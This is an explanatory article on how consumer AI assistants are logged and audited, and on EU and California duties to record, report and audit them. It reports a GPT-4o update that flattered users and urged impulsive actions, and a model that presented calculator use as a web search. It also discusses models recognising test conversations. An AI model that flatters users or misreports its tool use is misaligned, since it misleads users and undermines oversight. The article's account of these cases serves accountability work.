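# Auditing and logging what consumer AI assistants do when no one is watching

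## How a consumer assistant can go unobserved

A consumer AI assistant is a chatbot, companion, voice assistant or agent that a company offers to the public as a finished product. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Each combines a language model with hidden instructions, a memory of earlier chats, filters, and tools such as web search. The operator is the company that offers the product, whether or not it trained the model. People use these assistants alone, often on subjects they discuss with nobody else, and hardly anyone but the user reads the replies. The two ways to find out what happened are logging, which records events as they occur, and auditing, which examines the product or the record against a stated standard.

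### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it went beyond compliments to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the 27th, the company changed the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

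OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT‑4o update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), attributed the sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. The second, longer account (2 May) described the pre-release checks, which the update had passed.

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions, on maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations tested mostly for direct harm by a malicious user, and also checked answers to high-stakes questions about suicide or health. They could miss flattery of a user who wasn't malicious and never asked such a question. No check in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and its researchers were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

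OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users liked the new version, but the update had added a training signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the company was testing the model on much the same measure it had just trained it to do well on. A flattering model passes such a test because it flatters users, and testing with more users would probably not have changed that.

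Some expert testers did notice something in the least formal check, the hands-on sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". They said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report from three employees that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are not quite consistent, and an outsider cannot resolve the difference without OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI launched the model based on the user data and later called this the wrong decision.

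The episode became known when users complained in public. The rollback did not fully fix the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the restored version. Although OpenAI ran the service, one of its first warnings came by email. As early as March, Altman and other leaders had heard from people describing extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT shed light on mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

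### Unread and unmarked

"Unobserved" can describe two conditions. A conversation is "unread" when no person looks at it, and "unmarked" when nothing in it suggests to the model that it is being tested.

A conversation with a consumer assistant can go unobserved in two senses: no person reads it, or nothing in it suggests a test. Ordinary private use is usually unobserved in both. A standard benchmark question does contain signs of a test, often strong ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when OpenAI asked its model GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, the model classified 5.4% of real traffic as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional evaluations made up mainly of synthetic examples. A later section covers whether models with this ability, known as evaluation awareness, also behave differently when tested. Even a conversation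 that is recognizably a test can go unread, because a company may run a hundred thousand test prompts and let a program score the replies.

The conditions also differ in timing. Any signs of a test in a conversation are fixed by the time the model replies, but a person can read the conversation later. If the operator logged a chat, a reviewer may open it the next week, so it is "unread" only until then. Reading stored conversations is therefore the closest an auditor can get to watching the assistant without giving it any sign that it is being watched. This makes logs valuable for auditing, but it also makes them a privacy problem.

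Conversations may be deleted before anyone examines them. When a user clears a chat, OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. It may keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Its authorised staff and contractors may open user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, or to improve models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI also says that it logs all such access, so it should be able to count the conversations people have opened. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, a small number of staff can see chats that users have allowed it to use for model improvement, and the company promises in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* to detach the user's identity before any review. Anthropic may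 still use chats for safety work if they are flagged by its safety classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. On a support page dated March 2025, Google (2025) stated that if human reviewers had seen a Gemini conversation, it kept that conversation for up to three years, even if the user deleted their activity. Under such a rule, the remaining conversations are disproportionately ones that somebody already chose to read, so an investigator looking a year later has a skewed sample.

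### One message through the product

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she can stop taking a medicine that makes her tired. The model receives more than the words she types.

A user's plan, region and account settings apply to her session, and the assistant may add memories from earlier chats and any custom instructions she has written. Even a temporary chat in ChatGPT can draw on existing memories if she allows it. Her session therefore already differs from a researcher's. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which identical prompts drew different replies from a bare model and from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions because of personalisation.

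The system prompt, which users normally cannot see, can also change how an assistant behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI first softened GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt, before it had replaced the model. Anyone tracking only model versions would have missed that change.

The product then picks a model, partly based on what the user pays. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced "GPT-6" in ChatGPT, but subscribers on Plus and higher plans got a model called GPT-6 Sol, free users got GPT-6 Luna, and the Pro reasoning option ran on GPT-6 Astra. The choice can also depend on what the user writes. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI had begun testing a router that could switch models when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The router decided message by message. ChatGPT would name the active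 model if the user asked, but The Decoder reported that users who didn't ask would not notice the switch. By October of that year, OpenAI (2025) described sending the parts of a chat that showed acute distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected the automatic mode or a model without step-by-step reasoning. So one model might answer the medicine question and another might answer a despairing follow-up in the same chat.

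A consumer assistant may search the web or use a connected app, but the display does not always match what it did. OpenAI found a behavior in GPT-5.1 that it named "calculator hacking," in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented the action as a search. A user who saw the search notice would have had no reason to doubt it.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for its models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, says that classifiers run on every request and also review memory, search results, files and material from connected apps. A user can therefore trigger a classifier with text she did not write. For some flagged subjects, Claude re-runs the request on a less capable model, shows a notice, and stays on that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Anthropic is also adding "a range of account trust signals" to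 these safeguards, so a tester's new account and a customer's old one may be treated differently for the same words.

The last stage is the reply on the user's screen, which is no longer always a block of text. With the GPT-6 release, ChatGPT can include calculators and other interactive elements in a reply. It can also start answering while it is still working and add findings afterwards. A log that stores only the final text would not show what the user saw at each moment.

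The table shows who can see what. The operator's column lists what the company can record, not whether it does so or whether anyone searches the records.

| Stage | User | Operator | Outside tester | What a regulator would need from the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and memory | Her own settings and memory controls | Everything it stores for the account | Only its own test accounts | The memory as it stood when she sent the message |
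| System prompt | Usually nothing | Full text and past versions | Nothing official; sometimes an extracted copy | The version in force at that time |
| Model routing | A notice, a label, or nothing unless she asks | The choice for each message | The same as a user | Routing records |
| Search and tools | Whatever summary the product displays | Each call and each result | The display in its own sessions | Tool-call logs |
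| Filters | A notice, a refusal or no sign at all | Each decision and what set it off | Refusals, with the cause left to guesswork | Filter decisions and thresholds |
| Displayed reply | The reply | A copy, until deletion | Replies to its own prompts | The stored copy, or the user's own |

Like an outside tester, a regulator can initially learn only what it can find by opening an account and typing messages. Users or the operator must supply anything more, either voluntarily or because a law compels them. The next two sections cover those laws.

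### Logs, audits, disclosure and black-box access

A log is a record that software makes automatically when an event happens, such as a message, a tool call or a filter decision. A note that an engineer writes the next day is evidence but not a log.

An audit is an examination against stated criteria. An internal audit is done by the operator's own staff, and a third-party audit by people independent of both the operator and its customers. The criteria matter as much as the independence. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with a model but had no agreed standard for sycophancy to judge it against, so OpenAI gave more weight to good metrics. OpenAI has since committed to treating such behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch.

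Disclosure is what an operator tells users, the public or an authority about its product, either voluntarily or because it has to. OpenAI's two posts on GPT-4o are fairly candid disclosures. OpenAI concedes in them that it said too little about the update in its release notes, but it chose what to include in the posts.

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs, but not the model's internals, the logs or the code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more. The first paper's claim that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice is harder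 to accept. For a consumer assistant, that depends on whether the auditor tested the app itself. Many auditors use the API, which software developers use to send requests directly to a model, and those requests may bypass the app's memory, instructions, router and filters.

### Three questions

An investigator has to establish what happened, how often it happened, and whether the evidence describes the product that people use.

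Auditors can learn what an assistant did in a particular conversation from a log or the user's own copy, but not from test prompts, which produce new conversations.

Examples, however alarming, do not show how often a problem occurs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a statistical sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. An outside tester would struggle to find anything so rare. If an assistant misbehaves in 0.07% of conversations and the tester runs 1,000 independent ones, the chance of seeing no case is 0.9993^1,000, or about 50%.

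Auditors can easily overlook the difference between a model and the app that uses it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested the models behind well-known chatbots, using one AI agent to play a person in a mental-health conversation and a second to rate the exchange. It reached the models through the API of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to them, rather than through the apps. Its results may be valid for the models but miss what a distressed person encounters in an app, where the app's router may have moved them to a different model. The gap can widen over time. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but announced no change to the API, so a tester could keep examining a model that the app no longer offered.

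Testing the real product has its own difficulties. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) notes that large-scale testing of chatbots requires either research access from the operator, which is rare, or an independent and expensive system for sending prompts and scraping the replies. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) allows a substitute for auditors who lack the resources for such a system or for manual testing. These auditors extract the system prompt, give it to the same underlying model and question that copy. To do this, they need to know which model the product uses, whether they have the real prompt and what outside filters the operator has added. They should also test how closely the copy matches the original. The paper's example is Khanmigo, whose underlying model was publicly known, though the operator was already planning to switch to another.

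*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of the products that assistants recommend, audits ChatGPT and Gemini through both the consumer interface and the API. The API let the researchers specify the model and hold the settings fixed. The consumer interface showed them what shoppers see, but ChatGPT did not tell logged-out visitors which model had answered.

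## Finding the duties that apply in the European Union

Three EU laws determine what the operator of a consumer assistant must record, disclose and open to inspection. The AI Act sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as search engines and social networks, and puts the heaviest duties on the largest. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company may keep about a person. An operator can first establish its role and its product's purpose under the AI Act, then check whether it also supplies the underlying model, count its EU users for the DSA, and work out how long the GDPR lets it keep its records.

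### Role and purpose under the AI Act

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, and also a company outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output. An American operator with French users is therefore covered. A person who uses an assistant privately has no duties under the Act.

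A company's duties depend on its role. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work. If a start-up builds a companion app on a rented model and sells it under its own brand, the start-up is the provider of the app and the model's maker is the provider of the model.

The logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes screening job applicants, marking exams and judging creditworthiness. The purpose that counts is the one the provider intends, so a general assistant normally falls outside the category even when a user asks it whether to stop taking a medicine.

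The definition of intended purpose covers uses described in promotional and sales material, so an investigator should read the advertising as well as the terms of service. A provider that markets its assistant for shortlisting job applicants has probably given it a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, a company that puts someone else's general assistant to a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

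### Six months of logs, starting in December 2027

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article lists fields to record only for certain biometric systems, and it does not expressly require a transcript, so a provider could argue that times, model versions and filter decisions are enough. Whether such a log would let anyone reconstruct a conversation depends on its design, which a later section covers.

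Under Article 19, the provider must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, which must also monitor the system and report serious incidents. Each company must keep only the logs it controls. If a bank's chatbot stores everything on the vendor's servers, the bank may have few logs to keep, so an auditor should find out early who holds which records. Other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, can change the six-month period.

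These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the purposes in Annex III. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before its date is exempt from these rules until its design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change, but the Act does not make this clear.

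Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require anyone to log what a consumer assistant says. After that date, it still will not require logging for most general chatbots.

### What the AI Act already requires

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to ordinary chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI by the start of the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. OpenAI can probably rely on that exception for ChatGPT, but it would be much harder for the maker of a companion chatbot with a human name, a face and a life story. The duty also applies to open-source systems.

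An outsider can check compliance with Article 50 by opening an account and reading the notice on the screen, which is possible for very few of the duties described here. But an operator can comply without revealing which model answered, whether a router switched models halfway through, or how long it will store the chat.

Article 55 of the Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to test the models, reduce the risks, and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2026.

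A serious incident is one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which providers may sign to help show that they comply, allows ten days for an initial report after a death and fifteen after serious harm to health. Article 73 sets the same two limits for high-risk systems, but it will matter little until the high-risk rules start to apply.

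The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. A suicide after months of conversation with an assistant could qualify if evidence connected the two. Flattery alone would not qualify, so the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have been reportable only if OpenAI had linked it to a particular death or serious injury. A company can report only what it knows about, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that in March 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

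The AI Act's reporting duties leave a gap when a companion app runs on another company's model. The duty in Article 55 falls on the model's provider, which may never learn that a user of the app was harmed. The app's provider sees the user's account and complaint, but the Act doesn't require it to report the harm unless the app is high-risk.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were in that category before. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million.

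The figure covers only those European users of ChatGPT who used its search function. Centrum.cz's Czech news report *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač* gives the period as the six months to March 2026. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) gives the previous figure, from October 2025, as 120.4 million. Both figures are OpenAI's own counts, and the Commission publishes such numbers without endorsing the method behind them.

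The counting method doesn't matter for ChatGPT, which is far above the threshold, but it could determine whether a smaller assistant crosses it. The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a case about Stripchat, an online platform that had declared about 31 million users. Its owner had subtracted 49% of visitors because they left after one page. The Commission rejected this and used a figure of about 62 million. In October 2026 the General Court held that the Commission may reject a company's figures if it gives sufficient reasons, even though neither the Commission nor the DSA prescribes a method. The operator of a chatbot that searches the web only sometimes should therefore record how it decided who counts as a search user.

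ChatGPT already had the general duties of a search engine. Designation adds several more.

**Risk assessment.** Under Articles 34 and 35, OpenAI must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service. These include illegal content, effects on minors, harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and threats to elections. It must do this every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must keep the assessment's supporting documents for three years, but this does not require it to store users' conversations.

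**Independent audit.** Article 37 requires an audit at least once a year, at OpenAI's expense. The auditor must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the preceding twelve months, and OpenAI must give it access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion. Unless the opinion is fully positive, OpenAI has one month to say what it will do about the recommendations. The first services that the Commission designated took on these duties in August 2023 and published their audits in late 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first audit would be published in spring 2028. A later section covers the results of the earlier audits.

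**Access for researchers.** *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains the two ways researchers can get data under Article 40. Researchers whom a regulator has vetted can request data for work on systemic risks or on how well OpenAI reduces them. Researchers without vetting, including those at non-profit groups, can use whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The second route excludes private chats, so it offers little to anyone studying private use. The first is more promising, but a company that does not hold the requested data, or whose security or trade secrets would be endangered by disclosure, can ask the regulator to amend the request. Researchers have not found the process easy so far. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and that applicants withdrew six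 of them.

**Advertising.** OpenAI must publish a searchable archive of the advertisements it shows. It began showing them to European ChatGPT users on the Free and Go plans in August 2026.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, though it has tended to move slowly. It designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later.

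The new duties begin four months after notification, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Four months from 31 August is 31 December, which matches the date PPC Land gives. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, which is a month too early. In early December 2026 the deadline was still a few weeks away, and OpenAI has said it is preparing to comply.

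### Conversations that never search the web

Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the new duties apply when ChatGPT answers the question about the medicine from what its model learned in training, without searching.

On the narrow reading, the designation leaves most conversations uncovered, according to a Politico report cited in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026). The DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not when she talks with ChatGPT about whom to vote for. OpenAI chose words that fit this reading when it told the news site PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service". Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped shape the DSA, also thinks that some of the chatbot's risks fall outside the strictest duties, though she regards this as a problem.

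Earlier decisions give the narrow reading some support. When the Commission designated Snapchat in 2023, an official said it had considered the social network but not the messaging, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts its first set of designations*. In January 2026 the Commission designated WhatsApp based on the users of its public Channels feature.

The broad reading starts from the European Commission's description of ChatGPT as a whole as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The Commission also claims powers to investigate "any related system". In similar words, Article 34 requires a company to assess the risks of its service and its related systems. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. Even if it isn't one, they argue, the design of the model affects which sources ChatGPT selects and cites,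 so OpenAI would have to examine the model anyway.

The broad reading looks stronger for ChatGPT than the Snapchat precedent suggests. Snapchat can separate private messages between people from its public feed. In ChatGPT, search and chat share a window and often a model, and ChatGPT can start a search on its own in the middle of a conversation. If only the replies that used search counted, the law could apply to one message and not the next, and an auditor would need the tool-call log to know which messages were in scope. It is also hard to see how OpenAI could assess the effect of search on a user's mental well-being while ignoring the rest of the chat.

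The chatbot Grok may provide the first real test. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had built Grok into its social network but had not assessed it in any of three annual risk reports. She argues that X should have included Grok, either as part of its service or as a related system. The Commission has been investigating X since January 2026, but when she wrote, on 3 December, it had not yet clearly defined which systems count as related. A ruling against X would strengthen the case for covering ChatGPT's conversations, but it might not settle it, because Grok's images spread publicly on X while most ChatGPT conversations stay private.

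For now, readers of OpenAI's first risk assessment should check whether it includes chats that don't use search. X's reports show that a company can leave out the part of its product that later causes problems.

### Limits on keeping conversations

The GDPR still applies alongside the AI Act, and it does not set a fixed number of days for which a company may keep a chat. The company must have a legal basis for keeping personal data, collect no more than its purpose requires, and delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them. It needs a further justification, such as explicit consent, for information about health, sex life, religion or political opinions, all of which people discuss with assistants.

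From December 2027, the provider of a credit-scoring system will be able to justify keeping its logs for six months by citing a legal obligation. The operator of a general assistant has no such obligation, so it must justify storage by some purpose of its own, such as investigating abuse, and that justification weakens over time. Keeping every chat for five years in case an auditor wants to see it would be hard to defend.

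Users can also demand deletion, though a company may refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. A transcript may still be covered by the GDPR after the user's name is removed, since people often identify themselves in what they write. A company can reduce the conflict between deletion and record-keeping by deleting the text early and keeping a smaller record of model versions, tool calls and filter decisions for longer. That record may still be personal data, and it will not show what the assistant said.

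All this also weakens the DSA's audits. Neither Article 37 nor Article 40 obliges OpenAI to preserve chats for inspection. If a user clears a chat in March, an auditor who arrives in December will normally find no record of it. The Commission can order a designated company to retain documents needed to check compliance, but the order can't recover what has already been deleted. A user who wants evidence of her own conversation is better placed, because the GDPR entitles her to a copy of the personal data that the operator still holds about her.

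### A worked example

Three invented products serve as examples. The first is a general assistant with web search and 60 million monthly search users in the EU, and it runs on its operator's own very large model. The second is a text-only companion app with two million EU users and no web search, and it runs on a rented model. The third is a chatbot that a vendor puts on the market in January 2028 and a bank uses to question its customers and score their creditworthiness.

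| Duty | General assistant | Companion app | Credit-scoring bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs | None | None | At least six months, for vendor and bank |
| Notice that it is an AI | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, and rarely obvious | Yes, unless obvious |
| Incident reports under the AI Act | Yes, as provider of the model | None for the app's provider | Yes |
| DSA audit and researcher access | Yes, once designated; reach over chats without search disputed | None | None |
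| Data-protection limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, alongside the six-month minimum |

Suppose the bank's bot turns down an applicant on 10 March 2028. The vendor and the bank must each keep the logs they control until at least 10 September. If the bot had been on the market since 2027 with no significant change to its design, the AI Act would not have required either of them to keep logs, although the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would still have protected the applicant. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. A bot that only collected the applicant's documents might qualify, but one that scores people would not, because scoring people is a form of profiling.

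The companion app has the fewest duties, although its conversations may be the most intimate. Adding emotion recognition could change that, because the Act treats it as high-risk. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, which come from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, so an app that guesses a user's mood from typed words falls outside the definition. If the provider adds a voice mode that detects sadness in the user's tone, the app would probably become high-risk, and from December 2027 the provider would have to keep logs.

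## Finding the duties that apply in the United States and China

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, so an operator's duties depend mainly on state law. California has gone furthest in regulating consumer chatbots. It passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025 and a stricter one on children's use of them in 2026, along with two laws about AI auditors.

### SB 243 and the audit it lost

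Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first of these laws, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) dates the final text 13 October. The law covers AI systems that respond in an adaptive, human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, the exclusions include customer-service bots, internal productivity tools, video-game characters and standalone voice-activated devices.

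California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, whereas the EU's high-risk rules often depend on what the provider intends a system to do. A general assistant with a memory and a friendly manner could therefore count as a companion chatbot in California even if its operator sells it as a work tool. A smart speaker would probably not be covered, even if a child talks to it often.

The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would take it for a human. It may not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. It must publish the details of the protocol and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind that user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures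 against sexually explicit material. A user injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous year, without identifying any user. A low number can mean that a chatbot's filter misses many cases. Suppose 10,000 users of each of two chatbots express suicidal thoughts in a year. If one filter catches 90% of them and the other catches 30%, the operators will report 9,000 and 3,000 referrals, and the second chatbot will look safer. To compare the two, a reader would need to know how many cases each filter misses, which SB 243 does not require operators to report.

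Drafts of SB 243 also required third-party audits, but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill. An outsider can read an operator's published protocol and test whether the chatbot follows it, but SB 243 does not give auditors access to the records behind the yearly figure.

### Reading the enacted text of Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his death. Many descriptions of the law are wrong because the bill changed late. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) mentions annual risk assessments, which the law does not require. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the chaptered text (the final version filed with California's Secretary of State), but the summary above it describes a yearly public report from the Attorney General,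 which the law does not require either.

The legislature removed several provisions that would have helped outsiders. The draft of late June 2026 required yearly audits and had operators send the full reports to the Attorney General, who would have written rules for the audits and let qualified researchers study anonymised, aggregated data from them. The enacted text requires audits every two years, has operators send the Attorney General only a summary, and does not give researchers access to the data.

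Most of Adam's Law applies only to operators that let under-18s use their chatbots. These operators must determine each user's age, mainly from a signal sent by the device's operating system or app store, or give all users the protections meant for children. An operator that bans children must explain on its website how it checks ages, but it doesn't have to conduct a risk assessment or an audit. The law will therefore produce little evidence about how chatbots treat adults.

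National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1119 replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with its own. SB 1119 sets no later date for removing the old duties, so they should end on 1 January 2027, but most of the new ones start on 1 July. This seems to leave a six-month gap in which neither law requires a chatbot to remind a child to take a break.

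### The risk assessment before release

From 1 July 2027, an operator must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment covers foreseeable physical and financial harm to children, severe emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. It must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm, cite the public benchmarks and research that the operator consulted, and describe any other tests. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify not running other tests. Operators must also take reasonable measures against the risks they find, and document them.

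The enacted text dropped the June draft's requirement that the assessment consider data from actual use, so an operator that holds millions of real conversations may assess its chatbot with invented prompts alone. The operator does not have to publish the assessment or send it to a regulator. The public instead gets a "child safety policy", a high-level description of the operator's protections.

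An update counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably have qualified. OpenAI did not test that update for flattery, which would be harder to defend under Adam's Law because operators must now take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving a child "excessive praise or flattery". But the operator decides whether a change is substantial, so it might assess a new model and not a rewritten system prompt.

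The law also sets rules that an outsider can test without any records. For a child, the chatbot must by default keep no memory of earlier chats, with some exceptions from the age of 16. It must send no push notifications and must limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or human, or encouraging the child to hide their use of it. A tester can check for such replies using an account that the product treats as a child's. A single bad reply would not prove a violation, because the law only requires the operator to take reasonable measures to prevent them.

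### Three years of preserved conversations

Unlike the EU's rules, Adam's Law requires operators to keep certain conversations. From 1 July 2027, if a record of a conversation with a child indicates serious self-harm or the risk of it, the operator must preserve that record in a usable and exportable form for at least three years. It may not delete the child's account during that time.

The duty applies when the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, or when it has given notice of a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. An operator that detects such a threat must either notify the parent (if the accounts are linked) or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, and may do both. Only notifying the parent clearly counts as giving notice, so an operator that only offers the crisis line could argue that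 it need not preserve anything.

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on 10 March 2028 that she plans to kill herself that night. If the operator detects this and notifies her mother, it must keep the conversation until at least March 2031. If her account isn't linked to a parent's, the operator may show her a button that calls the crisis line. She might then delete the chat, and under a policy like OpenAI's, the operator would normally erase it within 30 days. If the operator learns in June that she has died, it must preserve the conversation but may no longer have a copy.

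The duty also depends on a filter detecting the suicidal conversation, so the preserved conversations will mainly be ones that the operator recognised at the time or that became known through a tragedy. They would be valuable in an inquiry into a particular death but useless for estimating prevalence (the share of conversations in which a behaviour occurs). The law covers records of the conversation itself but does not expressly require the operator to keep the model version, the system prompt or the filter's decisions.

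### Two versions of the audit section

SB 1119 contains two sections numbered 21814, both about audits. One becomes operative only if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, becomes law and takes effect by 1 January 2027, and the other only if it does not. Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. California statutes normally take effect on the first day of the next year, and the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets no later date for the law as a whole, so the version that requires AB 1405 to be in effect should apply.

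SB 1119 refers to the date AB 1405 takes effect, which California law distinguishes from the date its duties become operative. An operator's objection that AB 1405 imposes little before 2029, when auditors have to register, would therefore not change the date that SB 1119 refers to.

Both versions have the same timetable. An operator must have an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later, and another every two years. It also needs one before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The operators that most need this early audit are the least likely to have it, because an operator that fails to look for a risk will not find an increase.

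The fallback version would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, and the report to describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. It would also have banned payment that depends on the result. The governing version lacks these safeguards and leaves the conduct of auditors to AB 1405.

AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 1 January 2029 and sets rules for those who have registered:

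- An auditor may not have a financial, business or other interest that could reasonably impair its independence, although it may accept reasonable pay from the company it audits.
- It may not audit its own work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company during the previous 12 months.
- The people who carry out the audit may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on it. An earlier draft extended this ban to 12 months after the audit.
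- The report must state the audit's limitations, including any important gaps in the evidence or access, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on independence and reporting if they follow their own profession's standards.

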